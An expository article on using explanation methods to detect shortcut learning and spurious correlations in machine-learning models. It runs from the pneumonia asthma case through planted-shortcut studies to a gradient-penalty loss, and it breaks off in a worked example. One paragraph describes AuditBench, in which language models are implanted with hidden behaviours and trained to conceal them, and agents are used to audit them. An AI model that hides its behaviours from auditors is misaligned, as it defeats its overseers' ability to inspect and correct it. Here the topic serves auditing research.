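# Using explanations to check whether a model is right for the right reasons and will hold up on new data

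## What does it mean for a model to be right for the right reasons?

Developers usually judge a machine-learning model by its accuracy on a test set, which consists of examples they held back from training. A high score shows that the model answers such examples correctly, but not how it does so. A model can score well by using a feature that accompanies the correct answer only in the data at hand. Explanation methods estimate which parts of an input a model's output depends on. Researchers have tried to use them to find and discourage reliance on irrelevant features, and to forecast how a model will behave when the data change.

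*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard cautionary case, a mid-1990s project to predict pneumonia patients' probability of death so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, where AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. But another system in the project learned human-readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real in the data because hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Without that care their risk is much higher, so hospitals that used a model with this rule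 to decide whom to admit could have sent them home.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same rule. They knew several ways to repair it, such as deleting the asthma feature, but rejected the networks anyway because nobody could see what else they had learned. There might have been a similar rule about pregnant women, for example, if they had also received aggressive care. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a person could find that weight and change it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. It had the best AUC in their comparison, yet it also contained the asthma rule. Testing could not reveal the problem, because the asthmatics in the test set came from the same records and had benefited from the same care.

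Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) retell this case in *Right for the Right Reasons*, with hospital readmission instead of death as the outcome. They call a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, but right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned generalise well and conform to what experts know about the problem.

A model can meet one of these two conditions without the other. The asthma rule contradicts medical knowledge, yet it holds for new patients as long as doctors keep treating asthmatics as they did. A model might also pick up a real signal that no expert has noticed, and its rule would then hold up on new data but look wrong to everyone who inspected it. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out that in medicine we may want a model to improve on human performance rather than copy it. They also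 discuss image classifiers that rely on texture. Such a classifier looks at the animal, as an expert would want, but mistakes a cat with an elephant's skin for an elephant.

Experts also may not know enough to judge whether a model's reasons are right. The readable pneumonia model lowered the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same problem they had found with asthma, but they wanted further investigation before removing either term.

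### Shortcuts, and why familiar data cannot expose them

Whether a rule "generalises" depends on which new data are meant. In-distribution data are drawn the same way as the training data, usually as a randomly chosen test set. Out-of-distribution data are drawn differently, for example from another hospital or another camera. A distribution shift is the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on.

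A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with it, while a core feature stays connected with the label when the data change. (Some writers use "shortcut" for the decision rule, or for the model's reliance on the feature.) *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates the distinction with the well-known task of sorting photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Most waterbirds in the photographs have water behind them, so a model can do well by classifying the background. The survey distinguishes two origins for such correlations. Some exist in the world, since waterbirds do live near water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when one photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. The survey also notes that which features are relevant depends on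 the task. If someone wanted to sort the birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's own characteristics would be spurious. So an explanation method can at most show that a model uses the background, and a person has to judge whether that is a fault.

A little arithmetic shows why a test score is such a weak guide here. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95 of every 100 photographs. A rule that reads the bird perfectly scores 100% and a rule that reads only the background scores 95%, which many developers would happily accept. More generally, if $f$ and $g$ are two rules and $P$ is the distribution of the test data, then

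$$|\text{acc}_P(f) - \text{acc}_P(g)| \le P\big(f(x) \neq g(x)\big).$$

The two rules' accuracies can differ by at most the share of examples on which the rules disagree. If the background always matched the bird, both rules would score the same on a test set of any size. But this bound holds only for $P$. If birds and backgrounds are paired at random, the background rule's accuracy drops to 50% while the bird rule's stays at 100%.

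In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve the task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three pass an in-distribution test. The network had learned to use position, so its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

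Ordinary training does not correct for this, because the training objective measures error only on in-distribution data and so leaves performance on other data undetermined. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) states this formally. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the consequence at scale in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. The models in a set had equivalent accuracy on held-out data but behaved differently on stress tests, which probe a model with specially chosen or altered inputs. This held in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

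Their paper also distinguishes two easily confused situations. In the first, the shortcut carries information that nothing else in the input supplies. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous. A classifier that uses the ink benefits from the doctor's judgement, so removing the ink should lower its test accuracy. The asthma rule looks like another example. In the second situation, which includes many perception tasks, the core features are enough to determine the label, and the model learns a shortcut only because nothing ruled it out. Here, a developer can hope to remove the shortcut without losing any accuracy on familiar data. In the ink case, by contrast, a lower test score may be a sign that the model's reasons have been corrected.

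Large recent models can still be right for the wrong reasons. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that come with medical images. It scored 80.89% with the images and 67.56% without them. On 175 questions that clinicians agreed require the image, it scored 66.28% with the image and 37.71% without it, where guessing gives 20%. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, the text-only score fell to 20%, which suggests that the model had been exploiting familiar combinations of question and options. *MIRAGE* (2026) found something similar across frontier models. For every pairing of model and benchmark it tested, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Models may still use the images they are given, as GPT-5's higher scores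 with images suggest, but a high score on an image benchmark is poor evidence of reading images.

### Attributions, and two ways to judge them

If the score can't show which rule a model uses, one can try to examine the rule itself. Most work on right reasons does this with attributions, which rate each part of an input by how much it mattered to the model's output. Four attribution methods come up repeatedly.

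- The input gradient is the derivative of the output with respect to each input feature; for an image, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) reads it as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the class score most.
- Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, add up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input.
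- Occlusion covers one part of the input at a time and records how the output changes, as *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did with a grey square to check whether a classifier was finding the object or using its surroundings.
- LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes random parts of an input many times over and fits a simple linear model to the outputs that result.

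These methods can give different results for the same model. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gradient gives $x$ no importance, though only $x$ raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients, with 0 as the baseline, give $x$ the full credit of 1. Both numbers are correct, but the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change at $x = 2$, while integrated gradients measure the contribution of $x$ to the whole change from the baseline. Ross and colleagues accept the gradient's limitation because it is quick to compute and a training procedure can penalise it directly. Sundararajan and colleagues also describe a weakness of occlusion. The output may fall only because a picture with a piece missing looks unlike anything the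 network saw in training.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, two qualities that people tend to conflate when they call an explanation good. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. In work on right reasons, researchers usually measure it as agreement with the reasons people give, such as the overlap between a heat map and the region an annotator marked. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computes. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will produce plausible reasons that may have nothing to do with the classifier's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement can't measure faithfulness, because people who already knew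 how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. The usual tests instead erase the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and check that the model's output changes.

A check for right reasons needs both faithfulness and plausibility, but faithfulness has to come first. The asthma rule was useful to the pneumonia researchers because it faithfully described the model and was medically implausible. A more plausible explanation of the same model would have hidden the danger.

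### Three questions for an explanation check

People who inspect explanations want to learn different things from them. Ribeiro and colleagues already distinguished trusting a single prediction from trusting a model, and treated the choice between models as a further task. For the purposes of right reasons, it helps to separate three questions:

1. Does this model rely on feature F?
2. Which of several models will do better after a distribution shift?
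3. Is this particular output correct?

A model can be right for the wrong reasons and still hold up on new data. A bird classifier that relies on the background still correctly identifies a duck on a pond. It may even outperform other classifiers on new photographs if these keep the old backgrounds but change something the other classifiers depend on.

Reliance on F is a property of the current model, and one can test for it by changing F and holding everything else fixed. Detecting this reliance is arguably the most direct use of attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME identified "Posting" as one of the words behind the classifier's predictions, though it has no connection with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in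 the atheism class.

Choosing between models requires predicting which will do better on new data. In the same study, the researchers made a second classifier by removing many of the words that would not generalise. It did worse on the newsgroup posts, 88.6% against 94.0%, but better on religious and atheist websites collected separately, 69.0% against 57.3%. Crowd workers who saw explanations from both could usually pick the one that generalised better. This is encouraging, but the study tested only one pair of classifiers, and the researchers had made them differ by removing words that any layperson could judge. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) tested whether explanations help predict accuracy on new data across a large set of models that answer questions about images. It scored each model on right-reason metrics, which measure whether the model uses relevant features and ignores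 irrelevant ones. In-distribution accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with out-of-distribution accuracy. Adding the right-reason metrics gave a correlation of 0.852, so they did not improve the prediction.

Ying and colleagues got a more favourable result for judging whether a single output is correct. They pooled four million predictions and measured each explanation's plausibility by comparing it with the human one. Among the most faithful explanations, the most plausible accompanied a correct answer about 90% of the time, and the least plausible about 12.5%. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility was essentially unrelated to accuracy.

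Even perfect answers to that last question would not show whether the model relies on F. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would get better at spotting errors but learn nothing about how the model works.

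## Can explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected?

A developer who suspects that a bird classifier relies on the background can test this by changing the background, and hardly needs an explanation method. Explanations would be far more useful if they could reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, and a few well-known cases suggest that they can.

### Wolves, horses and aeroplanes

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow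 and a wolf without it. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature it was using. After they saw LIME explanations of the same ten predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The conditions favored the method, though. Both errors pointed to snow, and nearly half the students had guessed it without any explanation. The researchers also asked each student how the algorithm told the animals apart, which gave them a reason to look for something odd. No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so part of the gain may come from thinking about them twice.

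Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found shortcuts that nobody had planted. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts, Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language because it had learned to read its questioners' facial expressions. It could not answer when it did not see their faces.

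The researchers compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises local image features statistically, and the other was a deep neural network. They did about equally well on horses, with average precision of 80.45% and 81.60%. The researchers explained both using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the model and divides it among the inputs, so that the shares add up to the output. The resulting heat maps highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag there, which had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers cut out the tag, and it classified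 a picture of a sports car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto it.

Nobody can read thousands of heat maps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps for a class into clusters for a person to inspect. For horses it produced four clusters: one for horse and rider, one for hurdles and other riding equipment, and two for the tag, in upright and in wide pictures. It also revealed a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed to be the sound one of the two models. The network needs square inputs, so the researchers had padded the pictures by repeating their border pixels. In aeroplane pictures this usually added plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use. The researchers had checked heat maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. Of all these cases, the aeroplane padding is the best evidence that an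 explanation method can expose a shortcut nobody suspected.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for the same problem in models trained without labels. Developers build many other systems on top of such models, so a shortcut in one can spread to all of them. In one experiment, the researchers passed chest X-rays from two collections through PubMedCLIP, a medical image model, and trained a classifier for COVID-19 on its output. The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-negative images in the more varied collection. The researchers traced the errors with BiLRP, a variant of LRP that explains why a model treats two images as similar, and found that PubMedCLIP was matching COVID-positive X-rays partly by text printed on them.

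General-purpose models used similar shortcuts. CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions, used a logo in the corner to match pictures of garbage trucks. Its accuracy at sorting trucks fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when the researchers put the logo on every picture. Two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, responded to the people in photographs of fish and hardly to the fish. When the researchers kept only photographs with people in them and rebalanced the classes, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and BarlowTwins's fell from 83.1% to 75.6%.

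Their last case shows how much it matters which features an explanation uses. A simple system for factory inspection flagged a product as defective if its photograph differed too much from photographs of products without defects. Heat maps over pixels mostly highlighted the real defects, along with some background that was hard to interpret. Kauffmann and colleagues then divided the credit among spatial frequencies as well, from coarse shapes to fine detail, and found that the background's contribution came mostly from fine detail. When they switched to a smoother method of resizing the photographs, which removes such detail but if anything improves image quality, the share of defects that the system missed rose from 4% to 26%.

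### A test with planted shortcuts

Discoveries like these don't show how often the same methods miss a shortcut, since nobody can count the ones that remain hidden. Measuring that requires models whose shortcuts are known in advance. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made such models for three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and telling ten dog breeds apart.

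They planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class. The first was a small hospital tag, the second a pair of vertical stripes, and the third a blur applied to the background. In the hand X-rays, for instance, the signal always went with the pre-puberty class. To confirm that a model had picked up the signal, they defined a spurious score. If $x \oplus c$ is image $x$ with signal $c$ added, and $j$ is the class that goes with the signal, then

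$$\text{score}(f) = P\big(f(x \oplus c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big).$$

This score is how often adding the signal switches the prediction to class $j$, among images that the model had put in another class. The researchers called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

They then compared heat maps using a standard index of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They read 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. There were three main measures:

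- Known-signal detection takes an image that contains the signal and compares the spurious model's map with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern takes an image without the signal and compares the spurious model's map with a normal model's. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would alert a user.
- False alarm makes the same comparison between the two models on an image that does contain the signal. A high value is bad here too, because the map would incriminate a model that ignores the signal. A variant compares the normal model's map directly with the ideal one.

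The methods included the input gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network. The results for the hand X-rays were as follows.

| Measure | Signal | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
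|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known-signal detection | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| False alarm, against ideal map | Tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

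All four methods find the tag when it is in the image, and Adebayo and colleagues report much the same for the stripes. None of the methods finds the blur. The best known-signal value for blur across all three tasks is 0.35, so the maps would give little help even to someone who suspected blur.

The false alarms are at least as worrying. For the tag, maps from normal models resemble the ideal map almost as closely as maps from spurious models do. In the dog task, input gradient maps even scored higher for models that ignored the tag (0.76) than for models that relied on it (0.71). A user who sees the tag highlighted therefore can't conclude that the model depends on it. They could find out by adding and removing the tag, as in the spurious score.

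Adebayo and colleagues also tried two methods that do not produce heat maps. The first was a version of concept activation called TCAV. The user collects images that share a concept, such as a wrist or a hospital tag. TCAV finds the direction in the model's internal representation that separates these images from others, then measures how strongly a class score responds to movement in that direction. When the researchers tested for each spurious signal directly, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it had trouble with the blur. They could not tell spurious models from normal ones for any of the signals when they tested only the anatomical concepts a radiologist would check. The second method, an automatic version that generates concepts by cutting images into segments, isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and failed on the stripes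 and the blur.

Training-point ranking lists the training images that most affected the model's error on a given test image. When the test image had the signal, more of the top-ranked training images had it too, including when the signal was blur. But the user has to pick a test image with the signal and then notice what the listed images have in common. A popular quality check for such lists, the share of top-ranked images that belong to the right class, was higher for the spurious models.

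### Why clean images reveal little

Part of the reason is that an attribution covers only one particular input, and a tag that is not in the picture can't receive any of the credit. Take a toy model for the hand X-rays whose output is

$$f(x) = b + 3\,t_1 t_2,$$

where $b$ measures bone development and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are two strokes of the hospital tag, equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The complete tag adds 3 to the output. In an image without it, the derivatives with respect to the strokes are $3t_2 = 0$ and $3t_1 = 0$. Integrated gradients from a blank baseline also give each stroke zero, because neither differs from the baseline. A sound model with $f(x) = b$ gets exactly the same attributions. Only when the tag is present do the two models come apart: each stroke then has a gradient of 3, and integrated gradients give each one 1.5.

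So the user needs to have an image that contains the shortcut, request an explanation for the class that goes with it, and recognise what the map highlights. The chance of this depends on who is looking. A developer with the original test set has a fair chance. If a fifth of the horse pictures carry a tag, there is only about an 11% chance that ten random ones will all lack it. If one in a hundred carried it, that chance would be about 90%. A hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere may have no images with the other hospital's tag, which is the situation the cause-for-concern measure simulates.

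The false alarms have a different cause. Some attribution methods respond largely to the image rather than to the model they are supposed to describe. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that methods such as guided backpropagation produce nearly the same map whatever weights the network has in its upper layers, where it computes much of its decision. Other work they cite suggests that even the plain input gradient of an ordinarily trained network may not show which features separate the classes. A map can therefore highlight a tag just because the tag is conspicuous in the image. Some of the highlighting may also reflect a real effect of the tag on the model. A spurious score below 0.1 means that the tag rarely changes the predicted class, but it can still have a small effect on the output.

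### What people made of the explanations

Similarity scores are only a stand-in for human judgement, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants assessed a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some concept activation scores, some training-point rankings, and a control group saw only the predictions. The researchers warned half of the groups about possible spurious signals and told the others nothing. These are the median ratings:

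| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led uninformed participants to clearly reject a spurious model, and that among informed participants only concept activation did. That is a fair reading, but the ratings favor explanations slightly more than the paper's title suggests. Even without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or concept activation rated the spurious model one point lower than the normal one, whereas the control group rated the two the same. Training-point ranking seems only to have made people more cautious about both models. Still, a rating of 3 for the spurious model is the middle of the scale,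 which is a weak response to a model that changes its answer at least 85% of the time when someone adds the right mark to a picture.

The results look much worse than those for the wolf classifier, and differences between the two studies could explain this. The graduate students in the earlier study saw two revealing errors and had to say what the classifier was using. Adebayo and colleagues' participants had the more realistic task of deciding whether a model was fit for use.

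### A signal that people may not be able to see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to how Adebayo and colleagues measured this. The cause-for-concern measure failed to tell ideal explanations from worthless ones when Cardozo and colleagues applied it to made-up heat maps. Perfect maps scored 0.991 and pure noise scored 0.996. The real results are also hard to interpret. In the hand X-rays, the tag models' maps on clean images had a similarity of 0.35–0.39 to those of normal models for three of the four methods. That is weak by the authors' own scale, so the maps did differ, but this may be because of the shortcut or just because any two separately trained networks produce somewhat different maps.

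Cardozo and colleagues separated these possibilities by training many models. For each planted artefact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, each from different starting weights. They produced explanations from 70 models of each kind, trained a second classifier on these to tell which kind of model an explanation came from, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, where guessing gives 0.5. Differences that arise by chance between two training runs can't help the classifier, because they don't recur in new models.

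The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of both kinds, the lowest loss that any such classifier can reach, in bits, is

$$1 - D_{\text{JS}}(E_{\text{spurious}}, E_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $E_{\text{spurious}}$ and $E_{\text{clean}}$ are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of model. $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if these distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The researchers report accuracy instead because real classifiers seldom come close enough to the optimum for the loss to be a good estimate. On this measure the perfect heat maps scored 0.823 and the noise 0.512.

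They tested real methods on two collections of computer-generated shapes, using a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image as the artefact. Every method did better than guessing. On flat shapes, integrated gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83, and a training-point method did slightly better. On three-dimensional shapes, integrated gradients scored between 0.987 and 1.00, and the score stayed above 0.98 even for images that neither contained the artefact nor belonged to the class associated with it. A person looking at the maps for those images would see nothing unusual. The toy model above predicts no difference in such images, so learning the shortcut must have changed how these networks process other things too.

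This shows that the explanations contain information about the shortcut. But the second classifier learned from thousands of explanations labelled "spurious" or "clean", from models with the same artefact as the ones in the test. Someone reviewing a single model has no such examples, and would have to know which artefact to plant to produce them. The classifier also only labels the model, without identifying the shortcut, whereas a person who spots a tag in a heat map knows what to remove. The two papers are therefore easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people can find an unknown shortcut with these methods, while Cardozo and colleagues tested whether there is anything in the explanations to find. Neither experiment tested whether a detector trained on some artefacts would recognise a different one, which is the most important question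 for practice.

### Letting a program do the suspecting

Many detection studies from 2025 and 2026 try to avoid relying on a human reviewer. Some still start by measuring how much each image region matters. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) discards patches of an image to find those that most affect the prediction. It identifies classes in ImageNet, a standard image collection, where several models rely heavily on something other than the object. Other studies have a program propose possible shortcuts and then test them.

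*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model agent that looks for unsuspected shortcuts in image models. The agent suggests an attribute that a model might depend on, generates or edits pictures to vary it, and records the model's scores. It then tests its conclusion on two new sets of pictures, one with the attribute and one without, and starts another round if the scores don't differ as predicted. The researchers built 130 object recognisers with known dependencies, such as a bird detector that responds more strongly to birds on beaches. The agent's descriptions predicted these models' behaviour better than those of agents that skipped the final check. The agent also found undocumented dependencies in widely used models. CLIP recognised teachers partly by their classrooms, and YOLOv8,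 an object detector, used crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

The agent had more trouble when a model had two dependencies. It found both in 80% of cases when the model needed both attributes at once, but in only 20% when either one was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first. It also did worse when the dependency was unusual, such as when an apron detector responded only to men in aprons. Li and colleagues attribute this to the language model's expectations, which limit the hypotheses it proposes. Human reviewers are limited in the same way, although a program can test many more guesses.

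For text, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) asks a language model to propose surface patterns as short pieces of code, so that a computer can check exactly which examples contain them. It keeps patterns that go with a label in two separate parts of the data, then tests whether the classifier uses them by rewriting examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. This test matters because a classifier may not use a correlation that exists in the data, such as the one between the word "never" and contradictions in a dataset of sentence pairs. On that dataset, the test confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns in BERT, an older language model, but only six in its successor RoBERTa, which did not use the contradiction patterns that BERT used. In a sentiment task, the classifier used none of the candidates. The confirmed patterns included well-known biases of the sentence-pair dataset.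 This is reassuring about the procedure, but it is weaker evidence that the procedure can find something new, since the language model's training data may have described those biases.

*AuditBench* (2026) applies a similar test to larger language models. It consists of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, many of them trained not to disclose those behaviours. Hidden behaviours differ somewhat from shortcuts, but in both cases the auditor does not know what to look for. An investigating agent did best with tools that only query the model, especially ones that use other models to generate varied prompts. Tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped. Several tools that did well when tested alone did not make the agent more successful.

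*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents another approach, for models that retrieve images for a text query. The method writes a caption for every image in a collection, extracts the things the captions mention, and checks which of them are more common among the model's top results than in the whole collection. It needs no labels, and nobody has to suspect a particular association beforehand. When the researchers searched a set of portraits for "good", one model tended to rank smiling faces higher. Across four datasets, the associations the method found predicted which images a model would rank highly, with an average AUC of 0.93.

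The captions may themselves be biased, but Parent and colleagues show that this need not matter much. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the captioner mentions something that is in the image, and $\beta$ the chance that it mentions the thing when it is absent. If $\Delta$ is the difference in frequency between the top results and the whole collection, then on average

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}.$$

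As long as $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, the method gets the direction of the bias right. But if the captioner never mentions something, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both zero, so the observed difference is zero too, however strong the model's preference. Captions seldom mention the kind of background blur that the heat maps missed. And even when something appears often among the top results, the model may be responding to something else that tends to appear with it.

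*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps the concepts that an image model represents internally, and the links between them, without using captions. It then flags concepts that the model uses for a class but that rarely occur with that class in unbiased surroundings. In one model trained on ImageNet, it found such concepts for freight cars and hummingbirds. Someone still has to decide which surroundings count as unbiased.

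Some shortcuts are hard for people to see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image compression leave in photographs. These traces can correlate with what the photograph shows. For example, in a large collection of captioned web images, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. To test the effect, the researchers recompressed ImageNet so that each class tended to have its own compression setting. As this link got stronger, the trained network did worse on ordinary test images and better on test images with the same link. A heat map would help little here, because the trace runs through the whole picture and a person would not see it in the highlighted area.

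Stojnić and colleagues instead detected the problem by checking whether a simple classifier could read the compression setting from the network's internal representation, and whether changing the setting affected what the network recognised. Both tests require someone to suspect compression already. However, networks that had learned the compression shortcut also became better at encoding resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not manipulated. A test for one such trace may therefore give some warning of others.

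## How does a loss penalise a model for relying on irrelevant features?

Ross and colleagues change the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so that it increases when the model's output is sensitive to a feature marked as irrelevant. The marked features stay in the training data. Deleting a shortcut is the simplest remedy once someone has located it, but Ross and colleagues argue against this because annotators may mark the irrelevant features imprecisely, so deleting them could destroy something useful. Scrambling the marked features instead requires different rules for images, text and tables. Much of the later work on explanation supervision, which trains a model with an added loss on its explanations, builds on Ross and colleagues' idea.

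### The three terms of the loss

Suppose there are $N$ training examples, each with $D$ features and one of $K$ possible labels. For example $n$, $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the right label and 0 otherwise, and $p_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to label $k$. The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 if an annotator has marked feature $d$ as irrelevant in example $n$, and 0 otherwise. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{weights}},$$

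where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the last two terms, and

$$L_{\text{answers}} = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk}, \qquad L_{\text{reasons}} = \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log p_{nk}\Big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{weights}} = \sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It is low when the model gives the right label a high probability. The last term, weight decay, is also standard and keeps the model's weights $\theta_i$ small.

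The middle term is new. It uses input gradients, which measure how fast the sum of all the labels' log probabilities changes with each feature $d$. The mask keeps only the gradients on irrelevant features, and the loss adds up their squares. Ross and colleagues found that log probabilities worked better here than plain probabilities. Using only the predicted label's log probability gave comparable but slightly less stable results, perhaps because that quantity changes abruptly when the predicted label changes.

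Each example has its own mask because a feature can be irrelevant in one example and important in another. The pixels that show sky in one bird photograph may show the bird in the next. An example without a mask adds nothing to the gradient penalty, so a developer can annotate only some of the data. If the masks cover every feature of every example, the penalty shrinks all the gradients, which can itself improve generalisation.

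### A worked example

A model with two features is enough to show the effect. Let $x_1$ be a core feature and $x_2$ a shortcut, and let the probability of the positive class be

$$p = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose training has produced the weights $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 3$. On a positive example with $x = (1, 1)$ the output is $\sigma(4) = 0.98$. The cross-entropy is only 0.018, so ordinary training has almost nothing left to correct. With two classes the summed log probability is $\log p + \log(1-p)$, and its gradient on the shortcut is

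$$w_2(1-p) - w_2\,p = w_2(1-2p).$$

Here that is $3 \times (-0.964) = -2.89$, and its square is about 8.4. If the shortcut flips to $-1$ while the core feature stays at 1, the output drops to $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$ and the model gives the wrong answer. With a shortcut weight of zero, the output would be $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ for either value of the shortcut, which is correct.

| Core weight | Shortcut weight | Output, shortcut as in training | Output, shortcut flipped | Squared gradient on shortcut |
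|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

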